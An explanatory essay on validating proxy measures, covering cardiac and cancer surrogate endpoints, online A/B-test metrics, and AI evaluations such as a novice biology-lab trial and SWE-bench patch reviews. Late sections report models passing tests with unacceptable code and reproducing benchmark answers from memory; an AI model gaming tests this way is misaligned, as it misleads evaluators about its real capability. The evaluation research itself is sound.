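A doctor who prescribes a drug because it improves a proxy relies on intervention-level association. Checking this association requires randomised experiments that measure both the proxy and the target. Medical researchers, who call proxies "surrogate endpoints", have run many such experiments and have methods for pooling their results.

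### CAST and the surrogate paradox

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief. Its organisers first tried the drugs on each patient and selected those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 of these patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on the placebo.

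The drugs had improved the proxy in every patient who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress the extra beats cannot explain the result. Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, patients with better surrogate values do better, and yet the treatment makes patients worse off. It can come about in three ways:

- The treatment does harm by another route. Encainide and flecainide can themselves trigger dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart.
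- The surrogate and the outcome share a cause that the treatment leaves alone, which is a form of causal Goodhart. Scarred heart muscle produces extra beats and also kills people, and suppressing the beats does not heal the scar.
- The treatment moves the surrogate in the wrong people. Suppose a drug raises a surrogate by 2 units in half of the patients, whose survival does not depend on it, and lowers it by 1 unit in the other half, who lose a year of life for each unit. The surrogate rises by half a unit on average, and the average patient loses six months.

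Validating by category can expose the third problem if the categories separate the two kinds of patient, but not the other two problems, which can occur in every category at once.

### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, summarise it as four criteria:

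1. The treatment has a significant effect on the surrogate.
2. The treatment has a significant effect on the true endpoint.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated.
4. The surrogate captures the full effect of the treatment on the true endpoint.

With $P$ for the proxy, $T$ for the target and $Z$ for the treatment a patient received, the fourth criterion is

$$f(T \mid P, Z) = f(T \mid P).$$

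Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict survival any better. The CAST drugs fail this test badly, because patients who took them died more often than we would predict from their counts of extra heartbeats.

The criteria are hard to apply to a single trial. The fourth requires proof that no effect remains, but a small trial will usually fail to detect a remaining effect even if there is one, so a poor surrogate can pass. The second, by contrast, would reject a surrogate that correctly predicted that a treatment has no effect on survival. Testing the fourth criterion also means comparing patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment, and randomisation does not make those patients alike. For example, someone whose tumour grew despite an effective drug may have a more aggressive cancer than someone whose tumour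 grew on a placebo.

### The two-level method

The recommended approach is now a method that Marc Buyse and colleagues set out in 2000, which pools many trials and measures association at two levels. In cancer research the target is usually overall survival, the time from randomisation to death from any cause. The usual surrogates are progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies, and disease-free survival, the equivalent for patients whose tumour a surgeon has removed. The method has four steps:

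1. The researchers collect individual patients' records from every available randomised trial of one kind of treatment in one disease.
2. They estimate how closely the surrogate and survival go together among patients, whichever treatment each received. The model has to allow for patients who were still alive when the trial ended.
3. For each trial they calculate two hazard ratios, one for the surrogate and one for survival. A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in the two arms, so 0.8 means a rate 20% lower with the new treatment.
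4. They plot the logarithms of the two hazard ratios against each other, with one point per trial, and fit a line. The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in survival effects that the line accounts for.

The patient-level result helps a doctor judge a patient's outlook. Someone who wants to use the surrogate instead of survival in the next trial needs the trial-level result, which measures intervention-level association.

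Mauguen, Pignon and colleagues (2013), in *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, applied the method to 60 lung cancer trials with 15,071 patients. They analysed six treatment comparisons separately and found trial-level $R^2$ values between 0.89 and 0.99. They also left out each trial in turn, refitted the line to the others, and predicted the omitted trial's survival effect. The actual effect fell inside the 95% prediction interval in 62 of 65 cases, as expected from a well-calibrated method.

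A trial's sponsor cannot tell from an $R^2$ how large an effect on the surrogate is needed. Researchers therefore calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts some effect on survival. For chemotherapy after lung surgery, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.88. A new trial passes if the whole confidence interval for its disease-free survival hazard ratio lies below 0.88. An estimate of 0.80 would pass with an interval from 0.74 to 0.87 but not with one from 0.70 to 0.91, although both results show that the treatment delays recurrence or death.

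Treatments with modest effects will struggle to pass this test. In a trial with two equal arms, the standard error of a log hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. A trial that found a ratio of 0.80 would need about 1,700 recurrences or deaths to get its whole confidence interval below 0.88, and the 17 trials behind the threshold had only 2,525 in total. About 300 deaths would be enough to show a survival effect of the same size directly. If the ratio were 0.70, about 300 events would also be enough to pass the threshold. The surrogate therefore saves the most time when a treatment has a large effect.

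Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of new drugs, has published cut-offs for the trial-level correlation $r$. It accepts a surrogate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $r$ is at least 0.85 ($R^2$ of about 0.72) and rejects it if the upper end is below 0.70 ($R^2$ of 0.49). Otherwise, it relies on the surrogate threshold effect.

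The published intervals place all six of Mauguen and colleagues' comparisons above the upper cut-off, but some of these intervals look too narrow. One comparison had only six trials and an $R^2$ of 0.89, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.97. The standard method for a correlation between six equally weighted points gives an interval from about 0.32 to 0.99, which would leave this surrogate in the uncertain range.

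### Results by cancer and stage

Three other analyses allow a comparison across cancers. In *Correlation Between Early Endpoints and Overall Survival in Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2021), Shameer, Zhang and colleagues at the drug company AstraZeneca pooled published results for newer lung cancer drugs. In *Correlation between pathologic complete response, event-free survival/disease-free survival and overall survival* (2023), Gogate, Ranjan and colleagues pooled published results for the most common type of early breast cancer, in which the tumour responds to hormones but lacks the HER2 protein. Several of the Gogate team work for Bristol Myers Squibb or a consultancy, and drug companies benefit when regulators accept early endpoints. Xie and colleagues (2017) pooled individual patients' records for prostate cancer that had not spread, using the time until metastasis or death as the surrogate.

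| Setting | Surrogate | Trials | Patients | Patient-level $R^2$ | Trial-level $R^2$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, after surgery: chemotherapy or none | Disease-free survival | 17 | 5,379 | 0.83 | 0.92 | Mauguen and colleagues |
| Lung, locally advanced: radiotherapy with or without simultaneous chemotherapy | Progression-free survival | 15 | 2,552 | 0.85 | 0.97 | Mauguen and colleagues |
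| Lung, mostly advanced: newer drugs | Progression-free survival | 69 | Not given | Not measured | 0.52 | Shameer and colleagues |
| Breast, early, hormone-sensitive | Disease-free or event-free survival | 32 comparisons | 35,543 | Not measured | 0.83 | Gogate and colleagues |
| Colorectal, metastatic: first-line targeted drugs | Progression-free survival | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.45–0.69 | Earlier analyses cited by Shameer and colleagues |
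| Prostate, localised | Metastasis-free survival | 19 | 12,712 | 0.91 (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation) | 0.92 | Xie and colleagues |

The surrogates did better in early or localised disease than in advanced disease. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the analyses used different models and only some had individual patients' records. Mauguen and colleagues' figures use each trial's full follow-up, while a sponsor wanting an early answer would have only a few years of data. When Mauguen and colleagues used progression-free survival at two years to predict survival at five years, the $R^2$ for the six-trial comparison fell from 0.89 to 0.75, and in the other locally advanced comparisons it was between 0.77 and 0.95.

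In breast cancer, the decision can depend on how the trials are weighted. The correlation was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 0.96. The lower limit is just short of IQWiG's upper cut-off, so the decision depends on the surrogate threshold effect. This was 0.73 when Gogate and colleagues weighted the trials by the precision of the disease-free survival results, and 0.89 when they weighted them by the precision of the survival results. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.80 and an interval from 0.75 to 0.85 would pass only under the second threshold.

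Many published validations are much weaker than these. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival and found that only 11 measured association at both levels. Of the 47 that declared the surrogate valid, 24 reported a trial-level $R^2$ of at least 0.6, 8 had some other quantitative support, and 15 had no quantitative support. Those 15 included all three single-trial studies that declared it valid.

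### Drug class and line of treatment

Validity can also differ between treatments for the same cancer. Shameer and colleagues divided their lung cancer trials by how the drug works.

| Drug class | Trials | Trial-level $R^2$ | Rank correlation | Slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors, which release a brake on the immune system | 17 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.47 (0.29 to 0.64) |
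| EGFR inhibitors, which block a growth signal | 21 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.32 (0.15 to 0.50) |
| VEGFR inhibitors, which block the growth of blood vessels | 10 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 (−0.27 to 0.75) |
| Inhibitors of DNA repair | 6 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.82) |

The difference in $R^2$ between immunotherapy and EGFR inhibitors is weak evidence that progression-free survival is a good surrogate for the first and a poor one for the second. The rank correlations for the two classes are nearly the same, and the intervals for their slopes overlap a good deal. $R^2$, which here is the share of the real differences between trials that the line explains, is also hard to estimate from about 20 trials. The values of 0 and 1.00 for the smallest groups are probably accidents of small numbers. An earlier meta-analysis that Shameer and colleagues cite provides better evidence of a problem with EGFR inhibitors.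 It found a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.08 for targeted lung cancer drugs, with an interval from 0 to 0.31.

The lines for immunotherapy and EGFR inhibitors had similar slopes but different intercepts. This offset means that the same effect on progression corresponds to a different effect on survival in each class. Other pooled trials of PD-1/PD-L1 drugs showed worthwhile gains in survival alongside small gains in progression-free survival. A company that judged an immunotherapy drug by a line fitted to all classes together could therefore abandon it even though it improves survival.

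The way immunotherapy works may explain part of the offset. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* (Saad, Coart and colleagues, 2023) reports that tumours grow at first and then shrink in 2% to 9% of patients who continue treatment, possibly because immune cells entering the tumour make it swell. The standard criteria for progression, developed for chemotherapy, would count these patients as treatment failures.

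The line of treatment can matter too. In metastatic breast cancer, one meta-analysis found that effects on progression-free survival predicted effects on overall survival among previously treated patients, but not among those receiving their first treatment. A likely reason is that patients on their first treatment live longer after it stops working. Suppose a drug extends the average time to progression from 6 months to 9. If patients then live another 3 months, total survival rises from 9 months to 12, and the survival hazard ratio is roughly 9/12, or 0.75. If they live another 24 months, survival rises from 30 months to 33, and the ratio is about 0.91. The gain is three months in both cases, but detecting the second effect takes about nine times as many deaths. A low trial-level $R^2$ can therefore come from noisy estimates of the effect on survival as well as from a bad surrogate.

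Treatment after progression also affects the target. If patients in the control arm switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, the difference in survival shrinks even though the drug works. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (van de Weerdt, Duits and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem in prostate cancer. It reviews 16 trials of hormone-blocking drugs. Two showed that such drugs prolong life when given after chemotherapy, and the other 14 tested earlier use. In many of these 14, a large share of the control patients never received such a drug after their cancer progressed. The trials may therefore have overstated how much patients gain from starting early, and a surrogate that agreed with their survival results would overstate it too.

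van de Weerdt and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each drug class and line of treatment. This is sound in principle but quickly uses up the trials. Shameer and colleagues began with 81 trials and had six left for DNA-repair drugs, before any division by line of treatment.

### Tumour response

Tumour response, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, is available even earlier than progression-free survival. Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, collected 63 meta-analyses covering 20 types of cancer. The trial-level $R^2$ between response and overall survival ranged from about zero to 0.84, with all but one value below 0.60. Response predicted progression-free survival somewhat better, with most values above 0.40. Of 202 analyses,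 117 reported enough information to be scored against IQWiG's cut-offs, and of those, none scored high and 76 scored low.

The thresholds were also hard to reach. In one analysis of various solid tumours, a drug had to raise the response rate by 21 percentage points before researchers could predict any effect on survival. In a lung cancer analysis, the threshold was 55 points, which very few drugs reach.

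Cooper and colleagues found no clear pattern by cancer type. Results for a single cancer varied as much between studies, and between subgroups within a study, as results varied between cancers. Neither the type of treatment nor the line of treatment explained the differences. Real differences between cancers in how informative response is could easily have been missed, because only 40% of the meta-analyses reported a confidence interval, the reported intervals were mostly wide, and few cancers had several independent analyses. Anyone who picked the cancer with the highest published $R^2$ and relied on response there would probably be relying on an estimate that was high by chance.

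### Approving drugs on early endpoints

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a table of the surrogates it has accepted, arranged by disease, patient group and type of drug. Some can support regular approval, while others support only accelerated approval, which requires that the surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit and that the company confirm the benefit in later trials. The FDA does not assume that a surrogate accepted for one disease is acceptable for another. In 2024, for example, its advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept a sensitive test for remaining cancer cells as a basis for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

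The FDA has a looser standard than IQWiG. For accelerated approval in early breast cancer, it accepts complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains at surgery. In the hormone-sensitive type, Gogate and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between treatments' effects on complete response and their effects on event-free survival. The estimate came from seven studies, and its interval, −0.63 to 0.84, is too wide to support the surrogate or rule it out.

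The main advantage of early endpoints is that they give results sooner. In the lung surgery trials, half the patients were still alive after 8.2 years, and a company that waited for enough deaths would keep an effective drug from people who needed it. Trials that use early endpoints also need fewer patients, and treatments given after progression do not affect these endpoints. Accelerated approval began with HIV drugs, and measures of the virus in the blood proved to be good surrogates for illness and death. Saad and colleagues also report that later trials confirmed the benefits of several cancer drugs that the FDA had approved based on tumour response.

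Later survival results are less encouraging overall. The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer in 2008, after a trial in which it raised median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Further trials found smaller gains and no improvement in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011. Van de Weerdt and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Kim and Prasad of 36 cancer approvals based on surrogates. Five of the drugs (14%) had shown a gain in survival, 18 had failed to show one, and 13 had no published survival results. The 14% is therefore a minimum, but after a median of more than four years the missing results are also a problem. Van de Weerdt and colleagues also argue that surrogates save less time than their supporters claim.

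One compromise is to approve a drug on an early endpoint and keep measuring survival. In draft guidance from August 2025, the FDA recommends assessing survival for signs of harm in randomised cancer trials, even when another endpoint decides the approval. This would not prove that a drug prolongs life, but it could reveal a drug that shortens it, as the drugs in CAST did.

### Early metrics in online experiments

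Online companies test changes to their products with A/B tests, which randomly show some users the new version and others the old one. The result they care about, such as a customer's spending over several years, arrives too late to help them decide whether to launch a change, so they use an early metric such as clicks or visits. People who click more usually buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower sales. Companies, like drug regulators, therefore need evidence that a change's effect on the early metric predicts its effect on the later result.

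Online products provide far more experiments to pool than cancer trials do. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) describes a Netflix audit of 200 A/B tests with 1,098 versions. Predictions from 14 days of data agreed with the 63-day results 95% of the time, and 79% of the launch recommendations based on them were right. The second figure is more useful to someone deciding on a launch. Most changes to a mature product probably have little effect, and a proxy can agree with the target on those without being able to identify the changes that work.

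### Shared sampling error

A company can correlate the effects on a proxy with the effects on the target across its past experiments, much as cancer researchers do with trials. The usual calculation has a flaw, because it estimates both effects from the same people. If chance puts slightly more keen shoppers in one group, both clicks and profit will look higher there, whatever the change to the product did. The observed covariance across experiments is therefore the sum of two parts:

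$$\operatorname{Cov}(\text{estimated effects}) = \operatorname{Cov}(\text{true effects}) + \operatorname{Cov}(\text{sampling errors}).$$

Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both groups see the same product. The true effects are all zero, but if clicks and profit have a correlation of 0.6 among customers, the estimated effects will also have a correlation of about 0.6.

Cancer trials share this problem, since every death counts as an event for both progression-free and overall survival. If none of the lung cancer treatments had worked, the trial-level $R^2$ would still have been about as high as the patient-level one (0.77 to 0.87). Belin and colleagues point out that the common method, a regression weighted by trial size, ignores estimation error. A more elaborate version models the errors in both effects. Mauguen and colleagues used the common method, so their trial-level figures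 are probably too high.

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied the problem using 262 experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando and 69 candidate proxies for profit. To remove the shared error, he randomly split each experiment's customers into two halves and estimated the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on profit from the other. The two estimates come from different people, so their errors are independent and no shared error has to be subtracted. However, each estimate is noisier because it uses only half the customers.

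He then found that removing the shared error often does not help a company choose the best proxy. In an example from the paper, candidate A has a true covariance with the target of 1.0 and a shared-error covariance of 1.0, and candidate B has 0.8 and 0.4. The uncorrected totals are 2.0 and 1.2, which put A first by 0.8. Subtracting the shared error gives the true values, but A's lead is then only 0.2. The noise from the limited number of experiments is as large as before, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to identify the better proxy equally reliably.

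The example works because the better proxy also has the larger shared error, as was generally true at Zalando. The shared error depends on how strongly proxy and profit are correlated among customers, and its rank correlation with the split-half measure was 0.65 across the 69 candidates. Item-level association was therefore a fair guide to intervention-level association there, though CAST shows that this does not always hold.

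Simulations based on the archive measured how often each method ranked two candidates correctly. The uncorrected correlation did so 82% of the time. A mild correction, which adjusted only for noise in the proxy, raised this to 85%, but removing all the shared error lowered it to 64–73%, depending on the method. When Provenzano set the shared error to zero in the simulation, the uncorrected method was right only 60% of the time, so its advantage had come from the shared error.

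These results apply to ranking proxies. A company that wants to estimate how much profit to expect from a given rise in clicks still needs to remove the shared error, or its estimate will be biased. The archive also contains less information than its size suggests. Only about 10% of the variation in measured profit effects was real, and the interval around that estimate includes zero. A few experiments carried so much weight that the typical candidate had the equivalent of about ten experiments. On real experiments held back for testing, the methods performed in nearly the order the simulation predicted, but none of the differences from the uncorrected method was statistically significant. The target, profit during each experiment and the following four weeks, was itself a proxy for long-term value.

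Shared error also makes a proxy look better than it is when a company tests how well the proxy guides decisions. When Provenzano measured the proxy and the payoff on the same customers, the uncorrected method scored more than twice as high as when he used different customers for each (0.562 against 0.249).

### Checks by user segment

More time watching videos might predict that new users will stay but indicate fatigue in heavy users. Amudala's PROXIMA software checks for such cases by counting how often the proxy's effect within a segment of users is opposite in direction to the long-term effect for all users. In tests built from public data, this happened in 13% of segments for an advertising dataset and 68% for a video service.

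These percentages do not measure how often the proxy fails, because the method compares the proxy in one segment with the target for all users. A proxy that correctly detects harm to a small group therefore counts as wrong. A fair check would compare the proxy with the same segment's long-term result. In small segments, the proxy will also often have the wrong sign by chance.

PROXIMA's headline result is that decisions based on the proxy were right 98.4% of the time. This is weak evidence for the proxy, because a rule that launched everything without looking at any data would have been right just as often. All 50 advertising experiments had a positive long-term effect, and so did 29 of the 30 video experiments. The advertising experiments were also random subsets of one dataset with the same treatment, so their true effects hardly differed. The correlation of 0.42 between their estimated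 effects on visits and on purchases must therefore come almost entirely from shared sampling error.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses a more careful procedure, which Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe in *proxymate*. It asks four questions in order:

- Do the users with known outcomes represent the users the company cares about? If not, the software reweights them or reports that the gap is too large to correct.
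- Does the proxy track the target for individual users?
- Does the proxy lead to the same estimate or decision as the target for a whole group?
- Does the relation hold in other domains, such as later periods, other countries or different kinds of product change?

The second and third checks can run separately for each segment. The software can then combine the results in a meta-analysis, which helps to tell real differences between segments from chance. Darmon and colleagues distinguish segments from domains because a proxy that works for every age group today may still fail after a change in the product. They also prove that a common statistical correction makes estimates less accurate when the proxy was already adequate, so they recommend checking a proxy before correcting it.

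Darmon and colleagues describe six applications at Meta. Four produced a usable proxy, and these proxies now support about 7,500 experiments a year, about 7,000 of them on purchases that can take weeks to appear. In the other two applications, every candidate proxy failed. One of these failures stopped a team from training a personalisation model on biased outcomes.

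## Measuring the target directly: laboratory work and software patches

AI developers often rely on a test as a proxy for a practical effect, such as whether a model would help an amateur in a laboratory or whether people would accept its code. In many cases nobody has measured the effect, because that takes months of work. Researchers can still measure it once, carefully, and compare the result with what the test scores led people to expect. One such study provides much less information than the dozens of trials that cancer researchers pool, but it can show that a proxy is bad.

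### Biology tests and laboratory work

Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The usual proxy for this risk is a model's score on written biology tests, and the target is how much the model helps a novice with the practical work. Models used to score low enough to suggest they would give novices little help. But in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as Luca Righetti notes in a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A score that high doesn't show whether the model would help novices much with the practical work.

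Studies of people working at a computer suggest a large effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. But answering questions at a computer is close to what the written tests already measure.

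In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of the laboratory work itself. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

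The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The group with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The steps of a task follow one another, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. In its summary, *Does frontier AI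 enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the results as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

The models seem to have helped more with some tasks than others. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But access to a model could affect who keeps attending, so these two groups may differ in other ways despite the original randomisation.

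In molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than those without, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Cell culture mainly requires following a standard procedure, which the models could explain step by step, whereas the cloning task required exact answers to a specific problem. The trial cannot establish that this explains the difference, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and could start some only after finishing others.

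### Why the test scores and the trial disagree

One explanation is that written tests overstate practical help. Experts write the questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. If this explanation is right, the scores may measure the models accurately but still be a poor proxy, because the target also depends on the user.

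The other explanation is that the trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial was still large enough to contradict what experts expected. In a separate survey, biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's counts make a gain of more than about 7 points unlikely. But the ratio of the two forecasts, 2.25, is inside the trial's interval. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many extra people would succeed, but they may have been right about the factor by which models raise the success rate. The number of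 extra people is probably more useful for judging the danger.

The models in the trial are also old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' conversations by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Incorrect advice was therefore an obstacle in 2025, alongside a lack of hands-on skill, and newer models have probably reduced it. However, the accuracy of advice is itself a proxy for success in the laboratory. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, so how much they help novices is unknown.

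### Automated tests and the judgement of maintainers

In software, the proxy is whether a patch (a proposed change to a program) passes automated tests. The best-known benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The patch counts as correct if it passes tests the model has not seen. In practice, a patch also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, so their approval is a reasonable target.

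METR's *Research Update* (2025) made a first comparison on 18 tasks from two other open-source projects. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none ready to use. They recorded the following faults, and most patches had several.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
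| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests separated working patches from broken ones but gave little information about the other faults. The reviewers estimated that the four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, compared with about 80 minutes for a person to do a typical task from scratch, so the patches were useful but unfinished. Four is also a very small sample. If a third of all passing patches were ready to use, four chosen at random would include none that were ready about one time in five.

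The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to add a patch to a project.) Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 patches written by people, without knowing who or what had written each patch. The projects had already accepted all 47 human patches, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. Without this check, METR would have blamed the models for rejections caused by the maintainers' inconsistency.

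METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the share of tasks on which the model passed the tests. METR's averages imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. Across that range the gap would be about 16 to 29 points, so error in the adjustment is unlikely to explain it.

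The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, 23 for Sphinx, a documentation generator, and 43 for pytest, a testing tool. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be explained by chance in the sample of patches. But a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the difference may come from that person's standards rather than from the project.

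Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4 passed more tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted only slightly more of its patches because many of the additional passing patches were badly written. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

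METR also calculated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
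| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by the automated tests but joint last by the maintainers' decisions. Most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, which makes individual models' horizons imprecise, and METR trusts only the finding that the tests give much longer horizons than the maintainers' decisions do. The difference in ranking is therefore weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about using test scores to choose between models with similar results.

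METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the badly written patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better. But developers also train models to pass automated tests, which could raise test scores without improving the rest of the code. METR's data are not enough to tell whether the gap is growing. It seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but not in scikit-learn, and the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

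### Faults in the tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. To check, it had them review patches for 27 tasks that the tests had failed, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one. OpenAI has since found many more faulty tests, as it reports in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve reliably in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

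- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution does not need. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, which probably include many of the flawed ones. It amounts to 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the remaining tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

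These faults could make METR's gap too large, since some patches that failed the tests would have satisfied a maintainer. For a rough upper estimate of their effect, we can assume that every model failed all the faulty tasks, that these tasks make up 16% of METR's sample, and that maintainers would have accepted those patches as often as the ones that passed. The gap would then fall from 24 points to about 15, so the automated tests would still have overstated the models' success.

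OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail it remembered from the project's release notes. The tests required that detail, but the task description left it out. OpenAI then tested three models from different companies, and each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. A higher score can therefore mean that a model has seen more of the answers.

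OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated the flagged tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both figures may be too low, because neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed.

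Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were incomplete or misleading, so good patches could fail. Others had tests so weak that incomplete patches could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%, so the automated review was least reliable for the fault that inflates scores. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If between 27% and 34% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing some of the broken ones through weak tests, memory or lucky guesses, so adding back the points lost to unfair tests would not be enough to correct their scores.

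### Extending the results to other categories

One direct measurement can refute a general claim, such as that a patch which passes the tests is ready to use. It is much less informative about how proxy and target are related in unstudied categories. METR's maintainers covered 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the other nine supply 405 of its 500 tasks. If we treat the three gaps as a random sample, the standard 95% prediction interval for the gap in a fourth project is −37 to 93 points, which is too wide to be useful. All 12 projects are also open source, and a company that writes software for its own use may care less about documentation and style.

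In the laboratory trial, everyone in the group with models could use the same ones, so the trial cannot show whether models with higher test scores help novices more. It also included no experts, who could probably make better use of a model's advice and spot more of its errors. Righetti considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure.

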